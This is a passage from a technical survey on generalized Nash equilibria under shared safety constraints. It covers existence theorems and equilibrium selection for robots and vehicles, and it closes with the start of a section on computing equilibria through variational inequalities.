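A generalized Nash equilibrium satisfies the same inequality as a Nash equilibrium, but the inequality only has to hold for each player's feasible deviations. If the constraint is shared, a single set C of feasible profiles applies to all players, and $K_i(x_{-i})$ is the set of all $x_i$ for which the profile $(x_i, x_{-i})$ lies in C.

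In the crossing game without the crash, C contains (go, wait), (wait, go) and (wait, wait). At (go, wait), car 1 would lose by waiting and car 2 has no other feasible reply, so this profile is a GNE. By symmetry, so is (wait, go). The profile (wait, wait) is not a GNE, because either car can safely go and gain 3. The original game's mixed equilibrium is excluded because it gives a crash positive probability.

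The crash penalty L no longer matters. Suppose each car got a payoff of 5 from a crash. In the ordinary game, each car would then go whatever the other did, and (go, go) would be the only equilibrium. The GNEs would still be (go, wait) and (wait, go), although the waiting car would do much better by going. Something other than its payoff has to hold that car back, and the definition of a GNE does not specify what. A Nash equilibrium that satisfies the constraints is always a GNE but, as this example shows, a GNE need not be a Nash equilibrium of the unconstrained game. Boufous, El-Azouzi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Correlated Equilibria*, prove the same for games in which a signal, such as a traffic light, coordinates the players.

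### Debreu: a feasible reply to everything

Debreu's existence theorem assumes that each player's strategy set is closed, bounded and convex. Each player's payoff must be continuous, and quasi-concave in that player's own strategy, meaning that it never falls and then rises again along a line of those strategies. The set of player $i$'s feasible replies, $K_i(x_{-i})$, must be convex and nonempty whatever the other players do, and it must change continuously as they change their strategies.

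These conditions avoid the problem with Nash's proof in the crossing game, where his map leads out of the safe set. Debreu's map can leave the safe set without invalidating the proof, because he defines it on all strategy profiles, including dangerous ones, and applies a fixed-point theorem there. At a fixed point, every player's strategy is a best feasible reply to the others, so the profile satisfies all the constraints. Because the map must have a value at every profile, each player needs a feasible reply even when the others play dangerously.

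This requirement is reasonable in a market, since a consumer can always keep what it already owns. Blagojević and Schütte call it "very mild" because players without an admissible decision cannot play at all. For safety, it is a strong assumption. With three cars at the crossing, if cars 2 and 3 both go, they collide whatever car 1 does, so car 1 has no feasible reply. The same problem arises in Braouezec and Kiani's example of a cap on greenhouse gases. Each country may emit only what the others have left under the cap, so once the others have exceeded it, even zero emissions is infeasible.

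A designer can sometimes restore the assumption by narrowing the players' options. In the sharing game, if neither player can draw more than 1, drawing 0 is always a feasible reply. With the three cars, the same approach would mean letting only one car ever go.

The continuity condition also excludes more games than it seems to. Suppose the two cars in the crossing game go with probabilities p and q, and must never crash. Car 1 always has a feasible reply, because it can wait. It may choose any p when q is 0, but only p = 0 when q is positive, however small. This violates lower hemicontinuity, the part of the continuity condition that requires every feasible reply to have a feasible reply close to it after a small change in the others' strategies.

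Debreu's theorem does cover a soft version of the rule, such as a crash probability of at most 1 percent. Car 1 may then go with any probability up to the smaller of 0.01/q and 1, a limit that changes continuously with q. With L = 8, one GNE has each car going 10 percent of the time. Each would gain by going more often, but the limit prevents it. Each car's expected payoff is 0.28, slightly more than in the unconstrained mixed equilibrium.

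If the designer tightens the limit to one in a million, each car in the corresponding GNE goes with probability 0.001 and gets a payoff of about 0.004. As the allowed risk approaches zero, the equilibria approach (wait, wait), where neither car ever goes. That profile is not a GNE under the hard constraint, because either car could safely go while the other waits. Equilibria under increasingly strict soft limits can therefore approach a profile that is not an equilibrium under the hard constraint.

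Blagojević and Schütte weaken Debreu's convexity assumptions to a topological condition. They still require that feasible replies exist and vary continuously, and that the strategy space is compact, which for ordinary numerical strategies means closed and bounded. They illustrate why compactness matters with a game in which two players each name a natural number and the larger one wins. Whoever is not ahead can always name a larger number, so no profile is an equilibrium.

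A safety rule can cause the same problem if it excludes the boundary. If two robots want to be as close as possible but must stay *more than* a metre apart, they can always move a little closer, so no equilibrium exists. An equilibrium does exist if the rule requires *at least* a metre, because the robots can then stay exactly one metre apart.

### Rosen: a convex feasible set

By Rosen's theorem, as Braouezec and Kiani state it, a GNE exists if the shared feasible set C is nonempty, closed, bounded and convex, and each player's payoff is continuous and concave in its own strategy. Concave means that the payoff from an average of two strategies is at least the average of their payoffs. The theorem has no condition on feasible replies.

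The proof avoids infeasible combinations by choosing everyone's strategies together. For a feasible profile x, look for the feasible profile y that maximizes

$$\sum_i u_i(y_i, x_{-i}),$$

the sum of what each player would get by switching alone from $x_i$ to $y_i$. Because y has to lie in C, this map never leaves C, and Kakutani's theorem gives a profile x that is a best choice against itself. Now suppose that one player could gain by a feasible switch. The profile after the switch would be a feasible y with a larger sum, since the other players' terms would stay the same. That contradicts the choice of x, so x is a GNE.

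The triangle of the sharing game is convex, so Rosen's theorem applies there even if a player is able to draw 1.2 and leave the other with no feasible reply. (It guarantees at least one GNE. The game has a whole line of them.)

The sum can include payoffs at unsafe profiles, even though the theory forbids those profiles. In the sharing game, x = (1, 0) and y = (0, 1) are both feasible, but player 2's term in the sum is its payoff at (1, 1), which overloads the line. Rosen's proof needs that payoff to be finite and continuous with the payoffs at safe profiles. In traffic, each driver would need a payoff for collisions that the constraint is supposed to rule out.

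In *Existence of Nash Equilibria on Convex Sets*, Banks and Duggan (2001) drop this requirement and also let players have no feasible reply to some profiles, but they need the feasible replies to be lower hemicontinuous. *Equilibrium non-existence in generalized games* (Tóbiás, 2022) shows that their theorem fails without lower hemicontinuity, by constructing a game with a convex feasible set and the usual continuity and concavity properties but no equilibrium. Rosen's proof covers every game whose payoffs are continuous and concave at all profiles, so this example must fall outside that class. Convexity of the safe set is therefore not enough by itself, and a modeller who relies on Rosen should check that the payoffs are continuous and concave at unsafe profiles too.

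### Keeping a distance is not convex

Two robots meet head-on in a corridor. Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be their sideways positions from the centre line as they pass, and suppose safety requires $|y_1 - y_2| \ge 1$. They can pass with robot 1 at 0.5 and robot 2 at −0.5, or the other way round. The average of these two safe plans puts both robots at 0, where they collide, so the safe set is not convex. The same problem arises when a car can merge either ahead of another car or behind it. The robots' safe set consists of two separate pieces, one for each side on which they can pass.

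This constraint can leave a game without an equilibrium. Suppose robot 1 can choose any position from −1.5 to 1.5, while robot 2, which is wider, has to stay between −0.5 and 0.5. Robot 1's payoff is $y_1 y_2$ and robot 2's is $-y_1 y_2$, so robot 1 gains when both are on the same side of the middle, and robot 2 gains when they are on opposite sides. If robot 2's position is positive, robot 1 does best at 1.5, but robot 2 then does best at −0.5, and robot 1 in turn does best at −1.5. If robot 2 is in the middle, robot 1 has to be at least 1 to one side, and robot 2 gains by moving to the other side. No safe profile is therefore an equilibrium. Without the distance rule, both robots in the middle would be one.

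A convention that fixes the side in advance solves this problem. If robot 1 must pass on the positive side, the rule becomes $y_1 - y_2 \ge 1$, which is linear, so Rosen's theorem applies. The equilibrium is then (0.5, −0.5). Robot 1 would prefer the opposite wall and could switch to it safely, but the convention forbids this. Fixing the order of cars in a lane has the same effect. But someone has to make that decision outside the game, as with the stop sign at the crossing.

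### Jordan and Kamgarpour: convex for one player at a time

Jordan and Kamgarpour prove that a generalized Nash equilibrium exists under many shared constraints that fit neither Debreu's theorem nor Rosen's. They write each constraint as $c_j(x) \ge \alpha_j$ and assume that the payoffs and every $c_j$ are playerwise concave, meaning concave in each player's own strategy when the others' strategies are fixed. Each player's feasible replies then form a convex set, which may be empty, but the joint feasible set can be nonconvex or disconnected.

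They also need a condition on the boundary of the feasible set. At every feasible profile, each player must have a direction $\delta_i$ in which it can change its own strategy so as to loosen all the binding constraints at once:

$$\langle \delta_i, \nabla_{x_i} c_j(x) \rangle > 0 \quad \text{for every } j \text{ with } c_j(x) = \alpha_j.$$

Two examples illustrate the condition. In both, each player chooses a number between 0 and 1, and the constraint restricts the product $(x_1 - \tfrac12)(x_2 - \tfrac12)$.

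In the example that fails, the product must be at least 0, so the feasible set consists of two squares that touch at (½, ½). At that point, neither player can change the product by moving alone, so no suitable direction exists. Player 2's set of feasible replies also jumps there. It is [0, ½] when $x_1$ is just below ½, [0, 1] when $x_1$ is ½, and [½, 1] when $x_1$ is just above ½.

This blocks the proof, but an equilibrium still exists. Each square is an ordinary game with separate strategy sets, so it has an equilibrium. If that equilibrium is anywhere but the shared corner, concavity ensures that no player gains by moving into the other square. If both squares have their equilibrium at the corner, no player gains by moving in either direction, so the corner is a GNE.

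In the example that works, the product must lie between 1/111 and 1/11. The feasible set is now two curved bands in opposite corners of the square. The points (0.8, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.2) are feasible, but their midpoint is not, so Rosen's theorem does not apply. If one player chooses ½, the other has no feasible reply, so Debreu's theorem does not apply either. But both of Jordan and Kamgarpour's conditions hold, because the product is linear in each player's own number and each player can always change the product on the edges of the bands.

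Their proof works within one connected piece of the feasible set and shows that the piece is contractible, which means that it can shrink continuously to a point inside itself. A disc has this property and a ring does not. The difference matters because turning a ring moves every point of it, while every continuous map from a closed disc to itself leaves some point where it is. With two players, the shrinking goes in two stages:

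1. Player 2's strategy moves in a straight line to the centre of its feasible replies. The path is safe because those replies form a convex set.
2. Player 1's strategy moves to a fixed value, while player 2's stays at the centre of its feasible replies, wherever that centre goes. The boundary condition ensures that it moves without jumps.

A fixed-point theorem from around 1950, due to Eilenberg and Montgomery and to Begle, then replaces Kakutani's. Jordan and Kamgarpour apply it to the map in which players choose their best feasible replies one after another. They first change the payoffs slightly so that each best reply is unique, then remove the change by taking a limit. At a fixed point, no player can do better by moving within the piece. A player also cannot jump to another piece, because its feasible replies form a convex set, so a straight safe path connects any two of them.

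The argument works for every connected piece, so each piece contains at least one GNE, and the example with two bands has at least two. The last step needs convex reply sets. In the corridor example, this condition fails because robot 1's reply can jump from one side of robot 2 to the other, which leaves the game without an equilibrium.

For the crossing game, the theorem leads to the same conclusion as Debreu's. The crash limit $pq \le 0.01$ meets both conditions. The hard limit $pq \le 0$ fails the boundary condition because, if car 2 never goes, car 1 cannot loosen the constraint by changing $p$.

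| Shared constraint | Debreu | Rosen | Jordan and Kamgarpour | Does a GNE exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total draw at most 1, each player able to draw 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Crash probability at most 1 percent | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No crash, cars may randomize | No | No | No | Yes, by direct check |
| Product between 1/111 and 1/11 | No | No | Yes | Yes, at least two |
| Two robots at least 1 apart | No | No | No | Depends on the payoffs |

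The last row shows the most common safety constraint. With robot 2 at 0, robot 1 can be at −1 or 1 but not halfway between, so the distance rule is not playerwise concave. Jordan and Kamgarpour list collision avoidance as a use of coupling constraints, but their theorem does not cover it in this form.

The boundary condition is also harder to satisfy with more players, because as stated it applies to every player and every binding constraint. If the second and third cars in a lane are at their minimum gap, the first car cannot loosen that constraint, so the condition fails. Rosen's theorem still applies to the lane if the order of the cars is fixed. An equilibrium can be hard to find even when it is proven to exist. For playerwise concave constraints, even finding a feasible profile is NP-hard.

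### When safety depends on someone else's effort

All of this concerns shared constraints. If each player has its own constraint, a game can lack an equilibrium even when every function in it is linear. In Jordan and Kamgarpour's example, two players each choose a number from 0 to 1 and want it as low as possible. Each player's constraint is that the other's number must be at least 0.5.

Two drivers approach each other at night, and each chooses how far to dip the headlights, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Dipping is a nuisance for the driver who does it, but each driver can see the road only if the other dips at least halfway. A profile is therefore feasible only if both numbers are at least 0.5. Driver 1's constraint depends only on driver 2's number, so driver 1 can drop to 0 without violating it, and gains by doing so. The same is true of driver 2. Since both drivers can gain by deviating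 from any feasible profile, no GNE exists.

Debreu's assumption fails here as well. If player 2 chooses less than 0.5, no action by player 1 can satisfy player 1's constraint. Each agent has a safety requirement it cannot control, and the agent that can control it has no incentive to meet it.

If both constraints apply to both players, the problem disappears. Player 1 can no longer go below 0.5, because that would violate the constraint that protects player 2, and (0.5, 0.5) is a GNE. Braouezec and Kiani prove more generally that combining all the individual constraints into one shared constraint preserves every GNE of the original game and may add new ones. Sharing can only remove deviations, so a player who could not gain by deviating before still cannot. *Characterizing and Computing the Set of Nash Equilibria via Vector Optimization* (2021) contains the same result and mentions treaty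 obligations as a way to impose a shared constraint on nations.

Sharing a constraint also changes who bears the burden of meeting it. In another of Braouezec and Kiani's examples, two players choose contributions between 0 and 1, and each prefers to contribute less. Player 1 has to keep the total at or below 1, and player 2 has to keep it at or above 1/2. The only GNE is (0, 1/2), in which player 2 contributes everything. If both players must satisfy both limits, every split of 1/2 is a GNE, including the one in which player 1 contributes everything. A modeller who writes "no collision" as a shared constraint similarly assumes that each driver treats every other driver's safety as a limit on its own choices. This may be reasonable for a fleet with one owner, but it is a strong assumption to make about strangers.

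### Is it still a game?

The definition of a GNE applies to a complete strategy profile, in which every player's choice is already fixed. If the players choose at the same time, the model doesn't specify what happens when their choices clash, as they do at the crossing when each car plays its part in a different GNE. The definition also doesn't explain why a player would respect the shared limit when breaking it would be to that player's advantage. This is why such models are still called "pseudo-games", Ichiishi's term from 1983. *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (2021) states that such a model "is not technically a game".

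The same paper makes an exception for models in which the players move in turn and only the later player's options depend on the earlier player's choice. Such a model is a proper game, known as a Stackelberg game. At the crossing, car 1 goes first, and car 2 sees this and waits. The order of moves determines who yields and lets car 2 know what is safe before it chooses. It can also change the solution, because a Stackelberg equilibrium need not be a GNE. This approach works only if the first player's move leaves the second a feasible reply.

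A more common answer is that some rule binds the players. Boufous and colleagues list agreements, self-restriction and outside enforcement such as regulation as the usual explanations, but don't pursue the question. Braouezec and Kiani distinguish an external enforcer, who can fine players who break the rule, from an agreement that the players keep voluntarily. Neither fits easily into the model. A non-cooperative game by definition has no binding agreements, so the rule has to come from outside. But a fine is a penalty in the payoffs, so the modeler again has to find the right weight for it.

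The content of the rule also matters. Boufous and colleagues describe an intersection with a traffic light that always shows green to one driver and red to the other. If the rule forbids only outcomes in which both drivers go or both wait, two conventions satisfy it, "go on green" and "go on red". If the drivers follow different conventions, they either both go or both wait. A stricter rule, which tells each driver to go on green and wait on red, leaves a single solution. Each driver can also follow it without knowing what the other will do, which makes it a much better basis for safety than a ban on joint outcomes.

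Physical limits can sometimes replace rules. Blagojević and Schütte give the example of a gas network, in which the companies' total production may not push the pressure in any pipe above its rated maximum. A data link is a clearer case, because users cannot send more through it than it carries, whether or not they follow any rules. If they try, some of the data is lost, and the model is incomplete until it specifies whose. Physical limits do not help with collisions, because the crash itself is what keeps two cars from occupying the same place.

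The remaining reply is to treat a GNE as the end point of repeated adjustment. Each player observes the others' current choices, so it knows which responses are feasible, and then revises its own choice. The process stops when nobody wants to change. This works well for plans that cars exchange by radio before anyone moves, since an infeasible draft hurts no one. Meng and colleagues point out that if the adjustments are real movements, the constraint is guaranteed only once the players have settled at the GNE.

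## Choosing among several safe equilibria

Every generalized Nash equilibrium is safe, but each player chooses only its own strategy. If a game has several equilibria and the players choose strategies from different ones, the resulting profile may not be an equilibrium, in which case the definition does not guarantee that it is safe.

### When each player follows a different equilibrium

No equilibrium of the sharing game leaves capacity unused, because player 1, whose ideal amount is 1, could then gain by drawing more. Player 2 never wants more than 1/2, so player 1 gets at least 1/2. Every profile that meets these two conditions is a GNE:

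$$x_1 + x_2 = 1, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} \le x_1 \le 1.$$

Suppose player 1 has the equilibrium (1, 0) in mind and player 2 has (1/2, 1/2). Player 1 then draws 1 and player 2 draws 1/2, for a total of 1.5. Each has followed a safe equilibrium, yet the overload is as large as it would be with no limit.

More generally, if player 1 acts on $(a, 1-a)$ and player 2 acts on $(b, 1-b)$, they draw $1 + a - b$ in total. The line overloads when $a > b$, meaning player 1 takes more than player 2 meant to leave it. If each player picks an equilibrium independently and uniformly at random from the segment, the line overloads half the time. Either player can prevent an overload by acting on the equilibrium it likes least. But if both do so, player 1 draws 1/2, player 2 draws nothing, and half the capacity is unused.

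The crossing game can fail in the same way. If each car plays its part in the equilibrium it prefers, the cars crash. Caution is again safe but wasteful, because neither car gets across if both wait.

Some games have no such cautious choice. Suppose the two robots in the corridor both want to stay near the centre line, with costs $y_1^2$ and $y_2^2$, and must pass at least 1 apart. Two of the equilibria are (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). If the robots act on different ones, they end up on the same side and collide. Each position is safe against only one of the other robot's two possible choices, so a robot that doesn't know which side the other will take has to stop or find out.

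Realistic problems can have many equilibria. In *MultiNash-PF* (2024), two vehicles that meet head-on have two equilibria, since both can yield to their right or both to their left. A large obstacle between them raises the number to six. *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2020) reports eight equilibria when three agents cross an open space.

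Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search*, computed several equilibria of the same simulated driving problem and had each robot follow its part of a different one. In most of the tested cases, the robots collided. The researchers then had each robot observe the others' positions at every step, recompute the equilibrium that was best for itself, and move one step along it. Almost all scenarios still ended in a collision, including a highway merge and an overtake into the oncoming lane. The exceptions were simple situations, such as a racetrack on which the cars started far apart. The paper gives no counts, and having each robot choose the equilibrium that is best for itself is an extreme case. Still, the result shows that frequent replanning does not by itself correct a disagreement about which equilibrium to follow.

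### One price per player

The most common way to single out one equilibrium is to compare prices. In the sharing game, each player minimizes its own cost subject to the limit, so at an equilibrium each has its own Lagrange multiplier $\lambda_i \ge 0$ with

$$2(x_1 - 1) + \lambda_1 = 0, \qquad 2\left(x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) + \lambda_2 = 0.$$

A multiplier can be positive only if the line is full. It measures how much the player would save per extra unit if it could draw slightly more. Substituting $x_2 = 1 - x_1$ gives $\lambda_1 = 2 - 2x_1$ and $\lambda_2 = 2x_1 - 1$, so player 1's multiplier falls and player 2's rises as player 1 draws more.

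| Equilibrium | Price for player 1 | Price for player 2 | Cost to player 1 | Cost to player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 1/2) | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| (3/4, 1/4) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| (7/8, 1/8) | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/64 | 9/64 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

Rosen noticed that games with shared constraints usually have many equilibria, and he introduced a way to narrow them down. Someone fixes a positive weight $r_i$ for each player, and a GNE is a normalized equilibrium for those weights if $r_1\lambda_1 = r_2\lambda_2$. In the sharing game, this gives

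$$x_1 = \frac{2r_1 + r_2}{2(r_1 + r_2)}.$$

A larger weight for player 1 gives that player a lower price and more power. For example, weights of 3 and 1 select (7/8, 1/8). Only the ratio of the weights matters. *Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints* (2017) describes choosing the weights as a way to split the burden of the constraint among the players.

For any fixed weights, a normalized equilibrium exists if the game is feasible and meets Rosen's convexity assumptions. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) adds that the equilibrium is unique if the game is also strictly monotone, as the sharing game is. But if the weights aren't fixed, requiring the equilibrium to be normalized rules out almost none of the equilibria. As the ratio of the weights varies in the sharing game, $x_1$ takes every value between 1/2 and 1 except the two ends, where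 one player's price is zero. *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria* (Hall, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) cites a general version of this result, that with a single shared limit, every GNE at which all the prices are positive is normalized for some weights.

The variational equilibrium is the case of equal weights, in which all players have the same multiplier on the shared limit. In the sharing game, it is (3/4, 1/4) with a multiplier of 1/2, which is also the smallest weight at which a linear penalty removed the overload. A penalty of weight $w$ keeps a player from exceeding the limit only if that player's multiplier is at most $w$, so at $w = 1/2$ only the variational equilibrium remains.

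Equal prices do not always single out one equilibrium. Some games have several variational equilibria, and *Hierarchical Variational Inequality Problem for Noncooperative Game-Theoretic Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (2025) proposes that the players choose among them through a second game, so that they need no trusted centre. Collision avoidance causes a more basic problem. In the corridor, each robot faces a price of 1 at both (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), so equal prices determine how far each robot moves aside but not to which side. In the crossing game, the cars choose between "go" and "wait", so there are no marginal costs to compare.

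### Are equal prices fair?

Meng and colleagues, whose adjustment rules lead to the variational equilibrium, defend it by comparing it to an electricity market in which everyone trades at the same price. They also associate it with the best outcome for the group. This is true in the sharing game, where (3/4, 1/4) has the lowest total cost of any safe profile, 1/8. Hall and colleagues show that the variational equilibrium has the lowest total cost of any GNE when no player's cost depends on the others' choices. The result can fail when costs are linked. In their model of electric-car charging, the electricity price rises with total demand, and each player ignores how much its charging costs the others.

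The equilibrium selected by equal prices also depends on the units of the players' costs. Hall and colleagues let two identical cars share one unit of charge. Any split from (0.182, 0.818) to (0.818, 0.182) is a GNE, and equal prices give each car half. Multiplying car 1's cost by 3 leaves the set of GNEs unchanged, because each player compares only its own costs, but it moves the variational equilibrium to about (0.659, 0.341). In the sharing game, tripling player 1's cost moves the variational equilibrium from (3/4, 1/4) to (7/8, 1/8), which is the same as giving player 1 a weight of 3.

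A common price is therefore meaningful only if a unit of cost means the same thing for every player, as it might if all costs are in money. If players report their own costs, each can get a larger share by exaggerating them. Hall and colleagues suggest choosing the fairness criterion explicitly. One option is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the players' gains over some benchmark. Tripling one player's cost triples this product at every split, so the best split stays the same. If the benchmark is that neither player gets any power, the bargaining solution in the sharing game is about (0.61, 0.39).

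This choice affects safety as well as fairness. If player 1's software uses equal prices and player 2's uses Nash bargaining, player 1 draws 0.75 and player 2 draws 0.39. Together they overload the line by 0.14, although each program is designed to select a fair and safe equilibrium.

### Why a selfish player may refuse

The definition of a GNE gives players no reason to accept equal prices. Hall and colleagues call equal prices an extra criterion that the designer imposes. In Meng and colleagues' method, neighbouring players exchange their prices and follow a rule that makes them converge to the same value.

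Pustilnik, Loquercio and Borrelli (2025), in *Non-Normalized Solutions of Generalized Nash Equilibrium in Autonomous Racing*, give an example in which one player clearly prefers a different equilibrium. (They use "normalized" only when the players have equal Lagrange multipliers on the shared constraint.) Car 1 has a lane to itself. In the other lane, car 2 starts at position 0.5, behind car 3 at 0.75. Car 2's objective is to get ahead of car 1, and car 3's is to help car 1 by holding car 2 back. Both objectives also penalize effort. The only shared constraint is that car 2 may not pass through car 3.

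At an equilibrium, cars 2 and 3 finish at the same position x. Car 2's multiplier on the constraint is $1.5 - x$ and car 3's is $x - 0.75$. Both must be nonnegative, so x can be anything from 0.75 to 1.5. (The paper gives the lower end as 0.5, but below 0.75 car 3 would be reversing and could do better by standing still.) Equal multipliers select x = 1.125, so car 3 drives forward and makes room for the car it is trying to block. Its cost is then about 0.20, compared with −0.25 if it stays put and car 2 stops behind it. If car 3 plays the equilibrium it prefers while car 2 plays the one with equal multipliers, car 2 drives into car 3.

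Pustilnik and colleagues also simulated 100 two-second races on an L-shaped track. A car with a top speed of 3 metres per second started behind one with a top speed of 2.85, and both recomputed their plans at every step. When both cars assumed equal Lagrange multipliers on the collision constraint, the faster car overtook in 43 percent of the races. When the faster car assumed that its own multiplier was one-twentieth of its opponent's, while the opponent still assumed equal multipliers, it overtook in 54 percent. A difference of 11 points in 100 races is not strong evidence by itself, but it fits the paper's other examples, in which a car does better on its own objective by behaving more aggressively. The study counts overtakes, so it does not show how much riskier the races became.

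Many planners may end up with equal Lagrange multipliers by accident. According to Pustilnik and colleagues, standard solvers tend to find the equal-multiplier solution even when it isn't specified, and many papers do not mention the assumption. Two cars with similar software might then coordinate well in tests and fail when they meet a car with a different solver.

### Letting one player go first

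Fixing the order of moves selects an equilibrium without comparing costs. If player 1 leads in the sharing game, it draws 1 and leaves nothing for player 2. If player 2 leads, it draws 1/2 and player 1 takes the rest. As at the crossing, the leader gets the equilibrium it prefers, so both players would like to lead. If both believe they are the leader, they draw 1.5 in total in the sharing game and crash at the crossing. If both believe they are the follower, each waits for the other to move.

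Engle and colleagues obtain a similar ranking from a priority weight. Their planner searches for the collision-free equilibrium with the lowest value of

$$\alpha J_1 + (1 - \alpha) J_2,$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the robots' costs and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. At a simulated four-way intersection, robot 1 crosses first when $\alpha$ is at least 0.5, and robot 2 crosses first when it is lower. On a racetrack, the robot with priority takes the inside line at the final turn and wins. Priority has limits, however, because even with a high priority, robot 1 cannot get past robot 2 at the first corner.

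This works if all robots use the same $\alpha$ and the best equilibrium is unique. In one test, Engle and colleagues had each robot recompute the equilibrium that was best for itself. Each robot in effect gave itself full priority, and almost all scenarios ended in a collision. Engle and colleagues also criticize models with a fixed leader, which can make one vehicle too aggressive and the others too cautious.

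Identical agents have another problem, because software that makes one car try to go first will make the other try too. Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, cite reports of driverless cars from the same company blocking one another in parking lots and at narrow intersections without traffic lights. Such deadlocks are safe, but they show that even a fleet with one owner and the same software needs some way to assign different roles.

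### Conventions and traffic rules

A convention solves this by tying each agent's role to something both can observe. "Keep right" works in the corridor because two robots facing each other end up on opposite sides when each moves to its own right. The robots can be identical, and neither has to know who the other is. At a crossing, "give way to the car on your right" assigns different roles to two identical cars based on their positions. This rule fails when four cars arrive at once from four directions, because each has another car on its right and all of them wait.

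Qi and colleagues note that such rules fail when the other agent does not follow them. If one robot keeps right and the other keeps left, they meet on the same side of the corridor. Requiring uncertain drivers to wait makes a deadlock more likely than a crash, but two robots that are already too close to stop cannot wait.

Qi and colleagues analyse the problem with two robots that start between a left and a right charging bay, each with room for one robot. A joint plan is acceptable if the robots go to different bays. An action is "rational" for a robot if it belongs to at least one acceptable joint plan, so both left and right are rational for each. An action is "robust" if it leads to an acceptable plan whatever rational action the other robot chooses. Neither direction is robust, because the other robot may choose the same bay. A robot therefore cannot guarantee coordination with an unknown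 partner by choosing in advance, even if the partner takes only rational actions.

Their alternative is to keep both plans open until the other robot's behaviour shows which one to follow. Each robot maintains a number, its "opinion", that represents how strongly it favours one plan over the other, and updates it as it observes its partner. When the robot pays enough attention to its partner, the neutral opinion becomes unstable, and a small difference between the robots grows until they settle on one plan. In earlier work by the same group, two simulated airplanes had to swap places. If one committed to passing on a particular side, the other adapted. If neither had a preference, they sometimes circled clockwise and sometimes anticlockwise.

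In three case studies, the new strategy coordinated with every randomly matched partner that was willing to carry out one of the acceptable plans. The formal analysis covers two agents. It does not cover a hostile partner, or an inattentive one that acts outside both plans.

### Inferring the other agent's equilibrium

Peters and colleagues let a robot work out which equilibrium the people around it are following. The robot first computes a sample of equilibria by starting a solver from many random strategies. It then predicts how everyone would move under each one, compares the predictions with what it sees, and raises the weight of the equilibria whose predictions matched well. If two equilibria start out equally likely and the first movement is four times as likely under "pass right" as under the other, the probability of "pass right" rises to 80 percent. A second such movement raises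 it to about 94 percent.

The robot acts on the single most likely equilibrium instead of an average, since the average of two safe plans can be a collision.

In 100 encounters with two simulated humans, both this robot and the humans had lower costs than when the robot committed to a random equilibrium at the start. With three agents and a sample of 50 equilibria, the robot could plan in real time after the initial computation. With five agents and 150 sampled equilibria, a planning step took 3.2 seconds on average, which is too slow for traffic. The simulation also simplified the problem by assuming that the humans had already agreed with each other. Collision avoidance was only a penalty in the costs, so the lower costs do not show that a hard constraint held.

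Agents can infer which equilibrium to play only if they have time to observe each other and at least one has already committed. Two cars that commit at the same instant have nothing to observe. If both try to adapt, each may brake when it sees the other edging forward, then go when it sees the other braking, as people sometimes do when they meet in a hallway. Qi and colleagues mention that players who repeatedly switch to their best response can likewise cycle without settling on any equilibrium.

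A planner can reduce the risk of a wrong guess by considering several equilibria at once. *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025) describes a chase in which the pursuer's planner finds an equilibrium where the evader turns right at the boundary, while the evader's own planner finds one where it turns left. It proposes running the equilibrium search several times so that the pursuer's predictions include both turns.

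Agents can also misjudge what the others want. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) gives the example of a driver who wants to move into another car's lane. Each driver is wrong about which lane the other wants, so both drive too cautiously and block each other. An observer who assumes that the drivers understand each other would conclude that both want to stay in their lanes. The paper's method estimates each driver's goal together with that driver's belief about the other's goal. In a simulated driving scenario, it detected misunderstandings that the simpler approach missed. The method is meant to help an outside observer, such as a city that wants to improve traffic flow, explain a deadlock, and doesn't show either driver how to avoid one.

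Communication can remove much of this guesswork. *When Should Agents Coordinate in Differentiable Sequential Decision Problems?* (2026) studies how a team should decide when to communicate to rule out high-cost equilibria. This approach suits agents with a common goal. Qi and colleagues warn that messages can arrive late and that different kinds of agents may interpret a protocol differently. Competing car manufacturers would therefore first have to agree on what the messages between their cars mean.

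## Computing safe equilibria, with and without a mediator

Shared priorities, equal prices and inference from behaviour can all bring agents to the same equilibrium, but the agents or a mediator must first compute it. Whether a computer can do this in reasonable time depends on the agents' cost functions, the shape of the safety constraint, and whether the constraint is the same for everyone.

### One inequality for all players

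The easiest case is a shared feasible set C that is convex, like the triangle of the sharing game. Let $J_i$ be player i's cost, and collect the slope of each player's cost in its own strategy into one list:

$$F(x) = \left(\nabla_{x_1} J_1(x), \dots, \nabla_{x_n} J_n(x)\right).$$

A variational inequality is the problem of finding a profile $x^*$ in C such that

$$\langle F(x^*), x - x^* \rangle \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } C.$$

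The bracket is the sum of each player's slope times that player's change of strategy. In the sharing game, both slopes at (3/4, 1/4) are −1/2, so the bracket is $-\tfrac12(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which is never negative while the line is within its limit. At (1, 0), the slopes are 0 and −1. For a move from there to (1/2, 1/2), the bracket is −1/2, so (1, 0) fails the test even though it is a GNE.

If each player's cost is convex in their own strategy, every solution of the inequality is a GNE, because the inequality covers all safe changes by one player alone. It also covers changes that require players to move together, such as the move from (1, 0) to (1/2, 1/2), so it excludes most GNEs. The solutions are the variational equilibria, in which all players have the same Lagrange multipliers on the shared safety constraints.

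A game is monotone if

$$\langle F(x) - F(x'), x - x' \rangle \ge 0$$

for every two profiles x and x'. With a single player, this means that the marginal cost never falls as the strategy increases. With several players, it also limits how strongly they can affect each other's marginal costs. The sharing game is monotone, since the left side is twice the squared distance between x and x'. A game with costs $\tfrac12 x_1^2 + 2x_1x_2$ and $\tfrac12 x_2^2 + 2x_1x_2$ is not monotone, because each player's marginal cost depends twice as much on the other's choice as on its own.

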